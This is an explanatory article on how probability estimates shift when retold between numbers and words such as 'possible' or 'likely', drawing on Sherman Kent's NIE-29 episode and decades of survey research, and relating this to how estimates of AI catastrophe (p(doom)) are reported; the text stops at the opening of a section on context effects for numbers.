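# How probability estimates change between numbers and words when they are retold, and what this does to estimates of AI catastrophe

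## What does it mean for a probability to drift between numbers and words?

People express the chance of an event either as a number, such as "10%", or with an everyday word, such as "possible" or "likely". Forecasts often change from one form to the other when people retell them. A scientist gives a percentage, a reporter replaces it with "could", and a reader turns "could" back into a percentage that may be far from the scientist's. Drift means any change in an estimate, or in the event it refers to, between the original statement and a later retelling. Psychologists have studied the problem mostly in medicine, law, climate science and intelligence analysis. Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe now change between numbers and words too, as in September 2026, when one researcher's "more than 10%" reached the headlines.

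### The "serious possibility" of 1951

The classic case is NIE-29, a joint estimate that US intelligence agencies issued in March 1951 on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent served on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that oversaw the drafting. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent replied that his own were around 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who with his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean "very considerably lower" odds.

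Kent then put the question to his fellow Board members, whose answers ranged from odds of about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. All of them had approved the same sentence, after about twenty specialists had worked on the draft. This troubled Kent more than the planners' misreading did. NIE-29 was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording and nothing else. There was also no single number for a reader to recover from the phrase. A planner who took it to mean 20% would have agreed with one Board member and differed from another by 60 points.

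Kent was writing more than thirteen years after an informal conversation and an equally informal poll, so the exact odds he gives deserve some caution. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark published alongside Kent's essay, also found wide disagreement among 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Most answers for "serious possibility" fell between 25% and 95%. The most frequent answer was 60% among analysts, with a second peak elsewhere, and 70% among policy officers. Only about half of each group answered within ten points of that group's most frequent answer. Policy officers gave lower numbers than analysts for many other phrases, but for this one they showed no sign of the low reading that Kent met in 1951.

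After the conversation, the agencies quoted "serious possibility" again in CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), dated 4 May, and wrote that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. Neither document gave a number, so readers could not tell whether the odds had gone up. The agencies also wrote that events did not warrant the conclusion that an attack would take place that year. CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a background paper written soon afterwards, repeated "serious possibility" word for word when it summarized the review, but replaced that caution with a statement that events did not warrant "any change" in NIE-29.

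### Kent's table

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer and fellow Board member, tried to repair the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but saw that the distinctions were finer than the evidence supported. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five grades. The ranges in the last column follow from Kent's margins.

| Phrase | Central chance | Margin (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
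| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |

A 10% chance falls in the bottom row, so an analyst who followed the table would write "almost certainly not". That may be adequate for a harmless event, but it sounds dismissive when the event is a disaster. Kent saw the same problem with higher probabilities. He thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, yet calling it "unlikely" would "probably convey a much more negative attitude than you intend". His only remedy was to add a few words. He also warned readers that when analysts called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane, they meant there was about a 25% chance he would.

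Kent's table has no row for "possible". He reserved the word, along with "could", "may" and "might", for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose chances the analyst cannot estimate, so he forbade putting adjectives in front of it. The mistake in NIE-29 was adding "serious", which hinted at odds that the word was not meant to convey. Kent admitted that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a lowish chance, below 40, 30 or 20 percent, and later research supports his unease. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement across populations on most of them, with "possible" the notable exception.

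By Kent's rule, a writer who replaces "10%" with "could" removes the number without substituting another, but readers supply one anyway. Wark's respondents most often gave "could" a value of 50%, although they did not reach a consensus.

Kent never got the table adopted. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets objected that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds when the evidence doesn't support stating any. Kent called this fudging. But he granted them one strong point, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

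The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo-interpreters, who identified sites from aerial pictures, had their own definitions, and Kent judged that their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Someone who copied "probable" from a photo report into a national estimate would thus have lowered the chance from about 93% to about 75% without changing the word. The psychologists Dhami and Mandel (2021) recount in *Words or numbers?* that after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all intelligence organizations adopted lists that tie each word to a numeric range.

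### The basic terms

The table illustrates the vocabulary with a forecast of whether a Russian anti-satellite missile system will be operational within three years, which Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) used in an experiment. The reader's 60% and the later retellings are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric estimate | A chance stated as a figure or range | "It has a 75% chance to be operational" |
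| Probability word | An everyday expression of chance without a number | "It is likely to be operational" |
| Encoding | Choosing a word for a number one has in mind | An analyst thinks 75% and writes "likely" |
| Decoding | Taking a number from a word | A reader sees "likely" and thinks 60% |
| Round trip | One encoding followed by one decoding | 75% becomes "likely", which becomes 60% |
| Retelling chain | An experiment in which each person passes on the previous person's message without seeing the original | Ann reads "75%" and tells Ben "likely"; Ben tells Cal "it may well be" |

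Researchers usually measure decoding by showing people a phrase attached to some outcome and asking what number the speaker has in mind, which Juanchich and colleagues (2013) describe as translation. Salmen and colleagues took the retelling chain from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described it in 1932. They used it because people often hear about uncertain matters second-hand, in meetings or through the media.

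Estimates often make a round trip between numbers and words, partly because senders and recipients prefer different forms. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel report from earlier research that most senders prefer to give words and most recipients prefer to get numbers. They also report that people's sense of whether they have communicated successfully is unrelated to whether they have. That fits the Board of National Estimates, whose members did not realize they disagreed about what their own wording meant until an outsider asked.

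### What can change, and in which direction

An estimate includes a number, the event it refers to, the time span it covers, the person or group who made it, and how confident they were. Any of these can drift while the others stay the same.

NIE-29 has all of them. A reader who takes 65% for 30% has changed the number. NIE-29 predicted that satellite states' forces would carry out any attack, with "unofficial" Soviet help, so someone who retold the conclusion as the chance of a Soviet invasion would have changed the event, though possibly not the odds. The conditions are easier to lose, since a sentence reads well without them. A retelling could drop the time span, "in 1951", or the fact that the 65 to 35 odds were Kent's personal estimate and not the agencies'. It could also drop the admission at the start of the key sentence that it was "impossible to determine" which course the Kremlin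 was likely to adopt, which helps readers judge how far to trust the rest.

Retelling a probability without its time span can badly distort the claim. A 10% chance per year, if it stays constant, comes to about 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9^10). A reader who sees only "10%" could take it for the ten-year risk.

Kent and his colleagues once tried to prevent this sort of loss. They had to produce tables of how a foreign country might divide up a future stockpile of nuclear material. The tables were guesswork, and Kent and his colleagues feared that somebody would separate them from the written warnings, so they printed a notice in red across the tables forbidding their use without the warnings.

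For the number itself, it helps to separate error from bias. Error is how far retold estimates lie from the original in either direction. Bias is their average shift in one direction. In symbols, if the original is x and n people retell it as r₁ to rₙ:

error = (|r₁ − x| + … + |rₙ − x|) / n

bias = ((r₁ − x) + … + (rₙ − x)) / n

Suppose the original is 10% and four people retell it as 2%, 6%, 14% and 18%. They miss by 8, 4, 4 and 8 points, so the average error is 6 points, but the bias is zero because the misses above and below 10% cancel. If four other people retell it as 12%, 14%, 18% and 20%, the average error is again 6 points, but the bias is now also 6 points because all four missed upward.

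Averaging many retellings would recover the original estimate only if their errors were unbiased. Most readers see just one retelling, so even unbiased errors can mislead them. Small estimates have a further problem. A retelling can understate a 10% estimate by at most ten points but overstate it by up to ninety, so any error larger than ten points must be an overstatement.

### Subjective probability and p(doom)

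Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer who knows how many houses burned down in past years can work out a rate, and anyone with the same records can check it. A subjective probability is instead a person's degree of confidence that something is true or will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers routinely model states of opinion this way. One common way to give such a number meaning is to compare bets. Someone whose probability for an event is 10% should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls.

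The same number can express a speaker's confidence or a fact about the world. Dhami and Mandel observe that speakers tend to mark the difference by grammar, using "I am 75% certain" for confidence and "there is a 75% chance" for an external fact. A reporter who replaces the first wording with the second keeps the number but presents one person's opinion as fact.

Karl Halvor Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) cites findings that intuitive probabilities are overconfident when researchers compare them with how often the events occur. This comparison requires many forecasts with known outcomes. For example, a weather forecaster who has said "10%" on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them.

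Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. A person's probability of one is informally called p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes. These generally include human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. No standard method exists for estimating p(doom). Each person weighs arguments about how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to make it behave as intended, and how well governments will respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025) presents the reasoning of some critics, who hold that no valid probability can exist without past occurrences.

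"Doom" covers several outcomes, so one person can consistently give several numbers. Someone might put extinction at 5% and permanent disempowerment or worse at 20%. The second number can't be lower than the first, because it includes extinction. A retelling that attaches the 20% to extinction quadruples the person's estimate. Readers can check a misreported probability of rain or a house fire against data, but they can't do that here. Once a retelling has replaced the number with a word, they can recover it only by finding the original statement or asking the person again.

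Suppose a precaution would fully prevent a loss and costs a fifth as much as the loss. Someone who weighs average costs would buy it only if the chance of the loss were above 20%, so they would buy it at 70% but not at 10%. Replacing "10%" with "likely" can therefore reverse their decision. If the forecast says only that the loss "could" happen, they have no number to compare with 20% and must either guess one or ignore the forecast.

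## How differently do people read the same probability word?

Kent asked a handful of colleagues about one phrase. Researchers have since asked thousands of people what number they take from words such as "likely". On average, different groups rank the words in much the same order and often give them similar numbers. But within any one group, two people can differ by tens of percentage points on the same word.

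### Fifty years of averages

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) statistically combined the results of this research in a meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*. They searched four medical and psychological databases up to 2020, along with reference lists, and found 181 articles. They kept articles in which people had assigned percentages to probability words, excluding frequency words such as "often", and ended up with 21 articles from 1967 to 2018. They analyzed the 35 expressions that at least four of these articles covered.

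The averages ran from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite". The other 33 expressions were spread fairly evenly between them, and the widest gap between adjacent expressions was 12 points, between "perhaps" (50%) and "reasonably possible" (62%). Vogel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 35 expressions form a common vocabulary across studies.

The pooled averages are less precise than their decimals suggest. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages of individual studies differed by clearly more than chance would explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Participants ranged from American psychology students to Portuguese auditors, and some questions were about illness while others had no specific context. Half the samples had 70 people or fewer, and only one consisted of patients.

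The figure for "impossible" is also odd, since the word literally means 0%. Nobody can answer below zero, so a few people who use the word loosely raise the average. *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, Ott's survey of US physicians, found that 77% gave "impossible" a value of exactly zero.

### How far apart individual readers are

Two other sources show the spread better. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed English-language studies in which adults without medical training interpreted health information, and found 24 that asked participants for numbers. *CAPphrase*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, documents a much larger dataset from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) calculated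 the averages and spreads of 5,174 participants' answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. The quiz did not include "possible" or "very likely", so the table shows the closest phrases it did include.

| Word | Health studies: pooled average | Health studies: lowest and highest study average | Quiz: average | Quiz: middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 13.3–27% | 19.0% | 5–30% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 36.9–62% | 39.7% ("could happen") | 15–60% |
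| Likely | 71.9% | 66–94% | 72.6% | 60–85% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 75.2–93% | 85.3% ("highly likely") | 75–95% |

The two averages in each row are within four points of each other, even though the health studies go back to 1967 and the quiz drew mostly educated British and American volunteers. Individual answers varied much more, as the last column shows. About one quiz-taker in ten put "likely" at 60% or lower, and another one in ten at 85% or higher.

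People disagree most about some phrases for middling chances. The standard deviation, roughly how far answers typically lie from the average, was 4 points for "about even", 10 for "likely" and 18 for "could happen". It was highest for "realistic possibility", at 20.5 points. A tenth of respondents put that phrase at 25% or lower, and another tenth put it at 80% or higher. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, notes that the phrase is a standard term in British intelligence reports, where it officially means 40–50%.

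The most extreme answers in the health studies are even further apart. Patients and members of the public took "unlikely" to mean from 0 to 85% and "very likely" from 20 to 100%. Answers for "rare" ran from 0 to 80%, and for "common" from 10 to 100%. One patient could therefore take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean.

Some of these answers are probably mistakes. Kucharski's analysis excludes any answer more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, partly in case someone read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Thimons's figures, which include every answer, are consistent with such misreadings. "Highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely", even though the middle 80% of its answers run only from 1 to 20%. The middle 80% is therefore a safer guide to ordinary disagreement than the extremes.

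Professional training doesn't remove the disagreement. Ott asked 131 American-trained physicians to put a percentage on each of 27 words used in medical writing. Their average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The most common answer for that word was 50%, but 77% of the physicians gave a different one. For 22 of the 27 words, more than 70% gave an answer other than the most common one.

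Ott's conclusion that physicians misunderstand probability words over 90% of the time is too strong, because it counts a physician who answers 70% as having misunderstood a word when the most common answer is 75%. Most people also round their answers. The physicians gave answers ending in zero or five 78% of the time, and one in five of Kucharski's respondents rounded every answer. A five-point difference may therefore mean very little, but a standard deviation of 23 points is far too large to come from rounding.

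Avalanche forecasters, who use probability words in their work, disagree just as widely. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports survey results from Scotland for 19 forecasters and 112 members of the public. The forecasters' readings ranged from 2% to 50% for "possible", 8% to 64% for "likely", and 28% to 90% for "very likely", but their averages were within five percentage points of the public's. Both groups averaged just under 50% for "likely", well below the 72% in the table, because the subject of a forecast also affects how people read the word.

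Knowing a reader's background does little to predict what number they will give a phrase. In Kucharski's data, Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did for the same phrase, so a phrase that Britons put at 70% would get about 72% from Americans. In *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, 229 Polish–English bilinguals put numbers on 29 expressions in both languages. Their numbers differed between the languages for 13 of the expressions, but the differences were small and went in both directions. However, Vogel and colleagues cite one study in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions similarly but assigned them considerably different numbers.

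### One best number, or a range that fits

Nearly all of these surveys ask for one best number per word. Those answers are easy to average, but they don't show the range of numbers a person would accept for that word. When Ott let physicians answer with either a number or a range, they gave a range 30% of the time.

Psychologists describe the rest with a membership function. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) defines it as a score for how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 100%. The score runs from 0, if the word doesn't fit at all, to 1, if it fits perfectly. To measure the scores, researchers show a person a spinner with a colored sector and ask how well a word such as "possible" describes the chance of landing on the color. Or they show two spinners and ask which one the word fits better, and by how much.

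Suppose a reader gives these scores for "possible", and zero for every other chance tested:

| Chance | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting number is 30%, and anything from 10 to 70% is acceptable to some degree. To summarize the whole function, multiply each chance by its score, add up the results and divide by the sum of the scores:

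average = (10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.3 + 70 × 0.1) / 4.0 = 137 / 4.0 ≈ 34%

The average is higher than the best number because this reader accepts the word further above that number than below it. The standard deviation, weighted in the same way, is about 15 points. A second reader might score 30% at 1.0, score 20% and 40% at 0.5, and reject everything else. In a survey that asked for one number, both readers would answer 30% and appear to agree perfectly. But if a forecaster called a 60% chance "possible", the first reader would find that a little odd and the second would call it wrong.

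Readers accept a wide range of probabilities for some words. Wallsten and Budescu report a 1986 experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability that each word could mean. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and more than 50 for "possible".

People also differ in the shape of their functions. For "unlikely", 67% of the functions in one experiment rose to a peak and then fell, so those people thought some chances were too small for the word. Another 25% fell steadily as the chance increased, which would make the smallest chance the best example of "unlikely". Wallsten and Budescu caution that some of these functions may peak at a chance closer to zero than any the researchers tested.

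Such scores also predict what people do in other tasks, which suggests they measure more than how people fill in a form. In one experiment, people saw two probabilities, each in words or numbers, and had to pick the larger or smaller as fast as they could. A model that used the membership functions predicted their reaction times 70% better than the same model without them.

### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person

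A survey can show a wide spread of answers because people disagree about what a word means, or because each person's answers vary over time. The same person may write 60% for "likely" on Monday and 80% on Friday. The difference matters because a reader can learn what a colleague means by "likely", and correct for it, if the colleague uses the word consistently.

The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that each person reads a given probability word consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews that found this consistency, along with differences between people, but it also cites studies that dispute the consistency. In *Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample*, 966 Australian adults rated 60 expressions, and for most expressions the variability was unacceptably high both between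 people and within the same person.

Respondents to Kucharski's quiz also made ten quick comparisons, each time choosing which of two phrases meant the higher probability. In *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), the AI model Claude Fable 5 compared these choices with the percentages the same people gave. The choices matched the percentages 73% of the time when someone's percentages for the two phrases were less than five points apart, and 99% of the time when they were more than 40 points apart. Each person's readings therefore seem to vary by a few points, which is too little to explain why one person puts "could happen" at 15% and another at 60%. The quiz took place in one sitting, so it can't show whether a person's readings change over months.

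When someone uses the same phrase for different chances, the phrase may be vague rather than the person inconsistent. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people described 11 spinners in their own words on several occasions, using 111 different phrases in total. In about half of the cases, the chances to which one person applied a phrase varied more than the phrase's meaning varied between people. But someone who thinks "likely" fits everything from 55 to 85% is consistent in using it for 60% one day and 80% the next. Even a listener who knew exactly how this speaker used the word would not know which of the two the speaker meant.

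### People underestimate the disagreement

Readers who know how widely interpretations vary can ask for a number when it matters. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether doctors knew this. For each of 14 phrases, they asked the doctors for a range that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. The ranges included less than 65% on average, so the doctors underestimated the variation.

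Auditors, who use phrases such as "remote" and "highly probable" to decide how a company should report a risk, did worse. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994), in *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases*, questioned 49 audit managers about 17 phrases and six variations on them. The ranges that managers expected to include 90% of their colleagues' answers included only 56% on average. Amer and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't expect disagreement has little reason to ask what a colleague meant.

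These results may partly reflect a general overconfidence, which people also show when they answer factual questions. Wallsten and Budescu report that membership functions were wider for words someone else had chosen than for words people had picked themselves, so readers do allow for some vagueness in other people's language. But the doctors and auditors didn't allow for enough. In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten called the result an "illusion of communication", in which both sides finish a conversation believing they have exchanged the same estimate.

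### Are orderly averages good enough?

There is good evidence that people partly agree on what probability words mean. An article in Fortune (2026) describes people as having "a shared, if fuzzy, understanding" of words such as "likely". In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals gave nearly the same median values to 12 expressions. In Kucharski's quick comparisons, the ranking of phrases matched the ranking by percentages almost perfectly, which suggests that people broadly agree on the order of words such as "unlikely" and "likely".

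A predictable average helps a speaker who addresses a large audience. A health agency that calls a side effect "unlikely" can expect the public's average reading to be somewhere near 18%. But any particular patient may read the word differently, and that reading affects whether they take the drug.

It helps even less in the other direction, when a listener wants to recover one speaker's number. Suppose two strangers who took Kucharski's quiz talk to each other, and each uses a phrase to mean the number they gave it. If the quiz answers follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two people's numbers is 1.13 times the standard deviation, or about 12 points for "likely" and 21 points for "could happen". Over thousands of pairs, the gaps above and below would cancel, so there would be no bias, but the errors in individual conversations would still be large.

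For a single speaker, the errors may not cancel at all. About a tenth of the quiz-takers put "could happen" at 15% or lower. If one of them uses the phrase for a 15% chance, the average reader will take it to mean 40%, which is 25 points too high. If a forecaster writes "could happen" for a 10% chance, roughly nine in ten readers will assume 15% or more.

An average can also be a number that few people have in mind, as with "possible." *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that in the pooled human studies, people split into one group near zero and another near 50%, with an overall average of about 37%. A reader who took "possible" to mean 37% would therefore be far from what speakers in either group mean. The 19 AI models tested in the same paper stayed close to the human averages for most of the 11 expressions, but put "possible" at about 51%.

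Some AI developers have already used the average meanings of probability words to convert numbers into words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to express more doubt the more their answers vary when a question is repeated. They used Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis to assign a word to each range of confidence, such as "possible" for 40–55% and "likely" for 55–70%. The model learns to write "impossible" for anything from 0 to 10%, which fits the word's average of 7.24% in the meta-analysis. But three-quarters of Ott's physicians would take "impossible" to mean zero, so they would read a 10% chance as no chance.

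## What do "could", "unlikely" and "a chance" convey besides a number?

Two phrases can suggest the same percentage and still lead people to opposite decisions. "There is a small chance it will work" encourages a listener to try something, while "it is doubtful that it will work" discourages them. Surveys that collect only percentages miss this difference. The event being described also affects the number people infer from a word. They take "possibly" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia. Percentages are also open to these influences, but less so.

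### Pointing towards an event or away from it

"A small chance" and "doubtful" differ in directionality, which is whether a phrase points the reader towards the event happening or not happening, apart from the number it suggests. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture about his career, describes demonstrating this in the 1980s with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the "not quite certain" forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two-thirds chose the one who said "possible", even though that word suggested a lower probability, apparently because it pointed towards what happened.

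Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun later devised a test of directionality in which people complete a forecast with a reason. People give reasons for a rise, such as growing demand, after "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", and reasons against one, such as new oil fields, after "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because". People who disagree widely about a phrase's number nearly always agree about its direction. Even "a slight possibility" mostly prompts reasons why the event would happen. Direction is also separate from whether the news is good or bad. "A high risk of death" points towards the event, and "it is unlikely that you have been infected" points away from it.

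A phrase's direction affects what people advise. In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun told people about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. When people read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did. Both phrases suggest a chance of about 30 to 35%. Of the people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. Replacing that number with either phrase would have changed how many people recommended it, even though the chance stayed roughly the same.

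Whether people describe a probability positively or negatively can depend on how it has changed. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) found that people tended to call a 60% chance "probable" if it had risen from 30%, but "not certain" if it had fallen from 90%. A writer's phrase can therefore be a clue to what the writer had expected, even if the article never mentions an earlier estimate.

A phrase with a clear direction sounds like advice, so it also affects whom people blame. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser. The adviser told some of them that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially and others that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. They then imagined not buying the stock and learning whether it rose or fell. The adviser who had given a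 number kept more credibility if the stock rose, while the one who had said "unlikely" kept more if it fell. With high forecasts, "likely" and "about a 70% chance" left the adviser equally credible, presumably because both point towards a rise.

A second experiment by Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed the adviser's implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability less clearly. They conclude that experts should give forecasts as numbers and argue for their advice separately. This is especially relevant to unlikely disasters. Teigen reports recent work with Juanchich and others on climate forecasts, in which people tended to disregard low-probability events when a forecast called them "unlikely", but not when it said they had "a low probability".

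### Higher readings for worse outcomes

People also tend to read a probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied how people interpret such words in a doctor's predictions about conditions including warts, ulcers and skin cancer. The interpretations depended partly on how severe and how common the condition seemed. Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe event draws attention to the higher probabilities that a word might cover. Harris and Corner (2011) found that severity also raised the numbers people took from forecasts about environmental risks.

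An event's base rate, meaning how common it is, also affects the number people take from a word. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox gave students matched forecasts about events with different base rates. The students read "possible" and stronger terms as much higher probabilities when the event was common. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so when skin cancer is compared with warts, its greater severity raises the number while its lower base rate reduces it.

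Severity doesn't always raise the probability readers infer from a word. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, warned that readers of climate reports may underestimate the chance of the most damaging outcomes. They argued that people expect speakers to use stronger words for worse events, and so discount those words. A grave subject may therefore raise the number if readers suspect the speaker of softening the news, and lower it if they suspect exaggeration.

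### When "possibly" sounds like tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) propose in *Tactful or Doubtful?* that the severity effect arises because people often use probability words to be polite. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" may be quite sure that you are. In one count of American English speech that the paper cites, 39% of probability terms were used this way. When the news is bad, patients are more likely to think that a doctor is saying "possibly" only to be kind, and those who think so will conclude that the real chance is higher.

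Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so a difference in base rates would not explain a difference in the answers. For each condition, people rated how well every chance from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. The table shows the average of the chances that people rated as the best match.

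| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| All answers | 59% | 67% |

These estimates are well above the averages for "possible" in most surveys, so the differences between them are more informative than their level. Overall, people rated deafness eight points more likely than insomnia, but within each of the first two rows, the two conditions are only two or three points apart. The overall gap arises because 60% of people thought the doctor was being tactful when warning about deafness, against 17% for insomnia. If only 17% had thought so in both cases, the average for deafness would have been about 0.83 × 55 + 0.17 × 74 ≈ 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both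 conditions, severity had almost no effect on the estimates.

This fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that participants gave higher numbers because they thought the doctor was being tactful. They gave their numbers before choosing the doctor's motive, so some may have picked tact to explain a high number. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news. Harris and Corner's results suggest there are other ways severity can raise the numbers people infer, since a forecaster describing an environmental risk has less reason than a doctor to spare anyone's feelings.

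### Why "can" and "could" lead to the extreme

When people explain why something is risky, they rarely mention its probability. In a study Teigen recalls, fewer than 15% of explanations did. Instead, people said what "can" happen, for example that mountain climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed". "Can" fits any chance above zero, so asking what percentage it means reveals little. Teigen and his colleagues instead asked which outcome people would use it for.

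In a typical experiment, people saw a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. They then completed sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". For "can" and "possible", most people chose the longest time on the chart, which only 5 to 10% of the batteries had reached. For "will" and "certain", they tended to choose the shortest time. For "unlikely", they often chose a time longer than any battery had lasted. Researchers call this preference for the ends of the range the extremity effect.

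Because of this effect, people can call the same outcome both "possible" and "almost impossible". Teigen told a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one prize of $1,000. He asked what it was "possible" to win, and 80% of the students wrote $1,000. When he then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win, they wrote $1,000 again.

Readers often don't know that "could" marks the top of a range, and this causes trouble. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier climate experiment in which people saw a range of projections for sea-level rise. They chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise, although only 10% of the projections showed it, and later estimated its probability at 50%. Readers who never saw the projections would have even less reason to think of 10%.

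Until 2023, most of these studies gave participants the probability word and asked them to choose the outcome. Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people make extreme predictions when they can also choose the word. In their first experiment, 114 British adults completed the sentence "It is … that the battery will last for … hours" in whatever way seemed natural, and a similar sentence about how much a pair of jeans would shrink. Only 15% of the usable answers named an extreme outcome. Most people picked the most common result on the chart and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. About a quarter of the answers made no sense, but the result was similar when a new group chose words and outcomes from lists.

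People therefore seem to prefer extremes when they use certain expressions, not whenever they make predictions. In another experiment, 44% of the people who chose "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" for the battery paired the word with an extreme outcome, compared with 1% of those who chose other terms. The first group had only nine people, so the exact percentage means little, although the jeans question gave a similar pattern. The wording of the sentence also ruled out "can" and "could", so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have chosen those words.

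Overestimation was more general. In the first experiment, people gave their chosen outcome a 64% chance on average, about twice what the chart showed. In a later experiment, people who had picked the most common range estimated very accurately how many batteries fell within it but still overstated the probability, so they hadn't simply misread the chart. Juanchich and colleagues also tested whether people read "will last 2 hours" as "at least 2 hours", which would justify a higher number. Only a minority did, and their estimates were no higher.

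"Likely" causes a similar confusion in the middle of the range. Teigen describes a study in which a forecast of highway costs gave a 16% chance to the central band, $100–110 million, and the same chance to each end of the range. Although the chances were equal, 79% of participants called a cost in the central band likely, and few said this of either end. For quantities such as costs or temperatures, "likely" seems to mean "typical" and "could" seems to mean "as much as this". A table that assigns each word a percentage leaves out both meanings.

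People may have a reason to repeat extreme predictions even if they wouldn't make them themselves. In the final experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, participants judged extreme and middling predictions equally correct, but found the middling ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting.

### Numbers depend on context too

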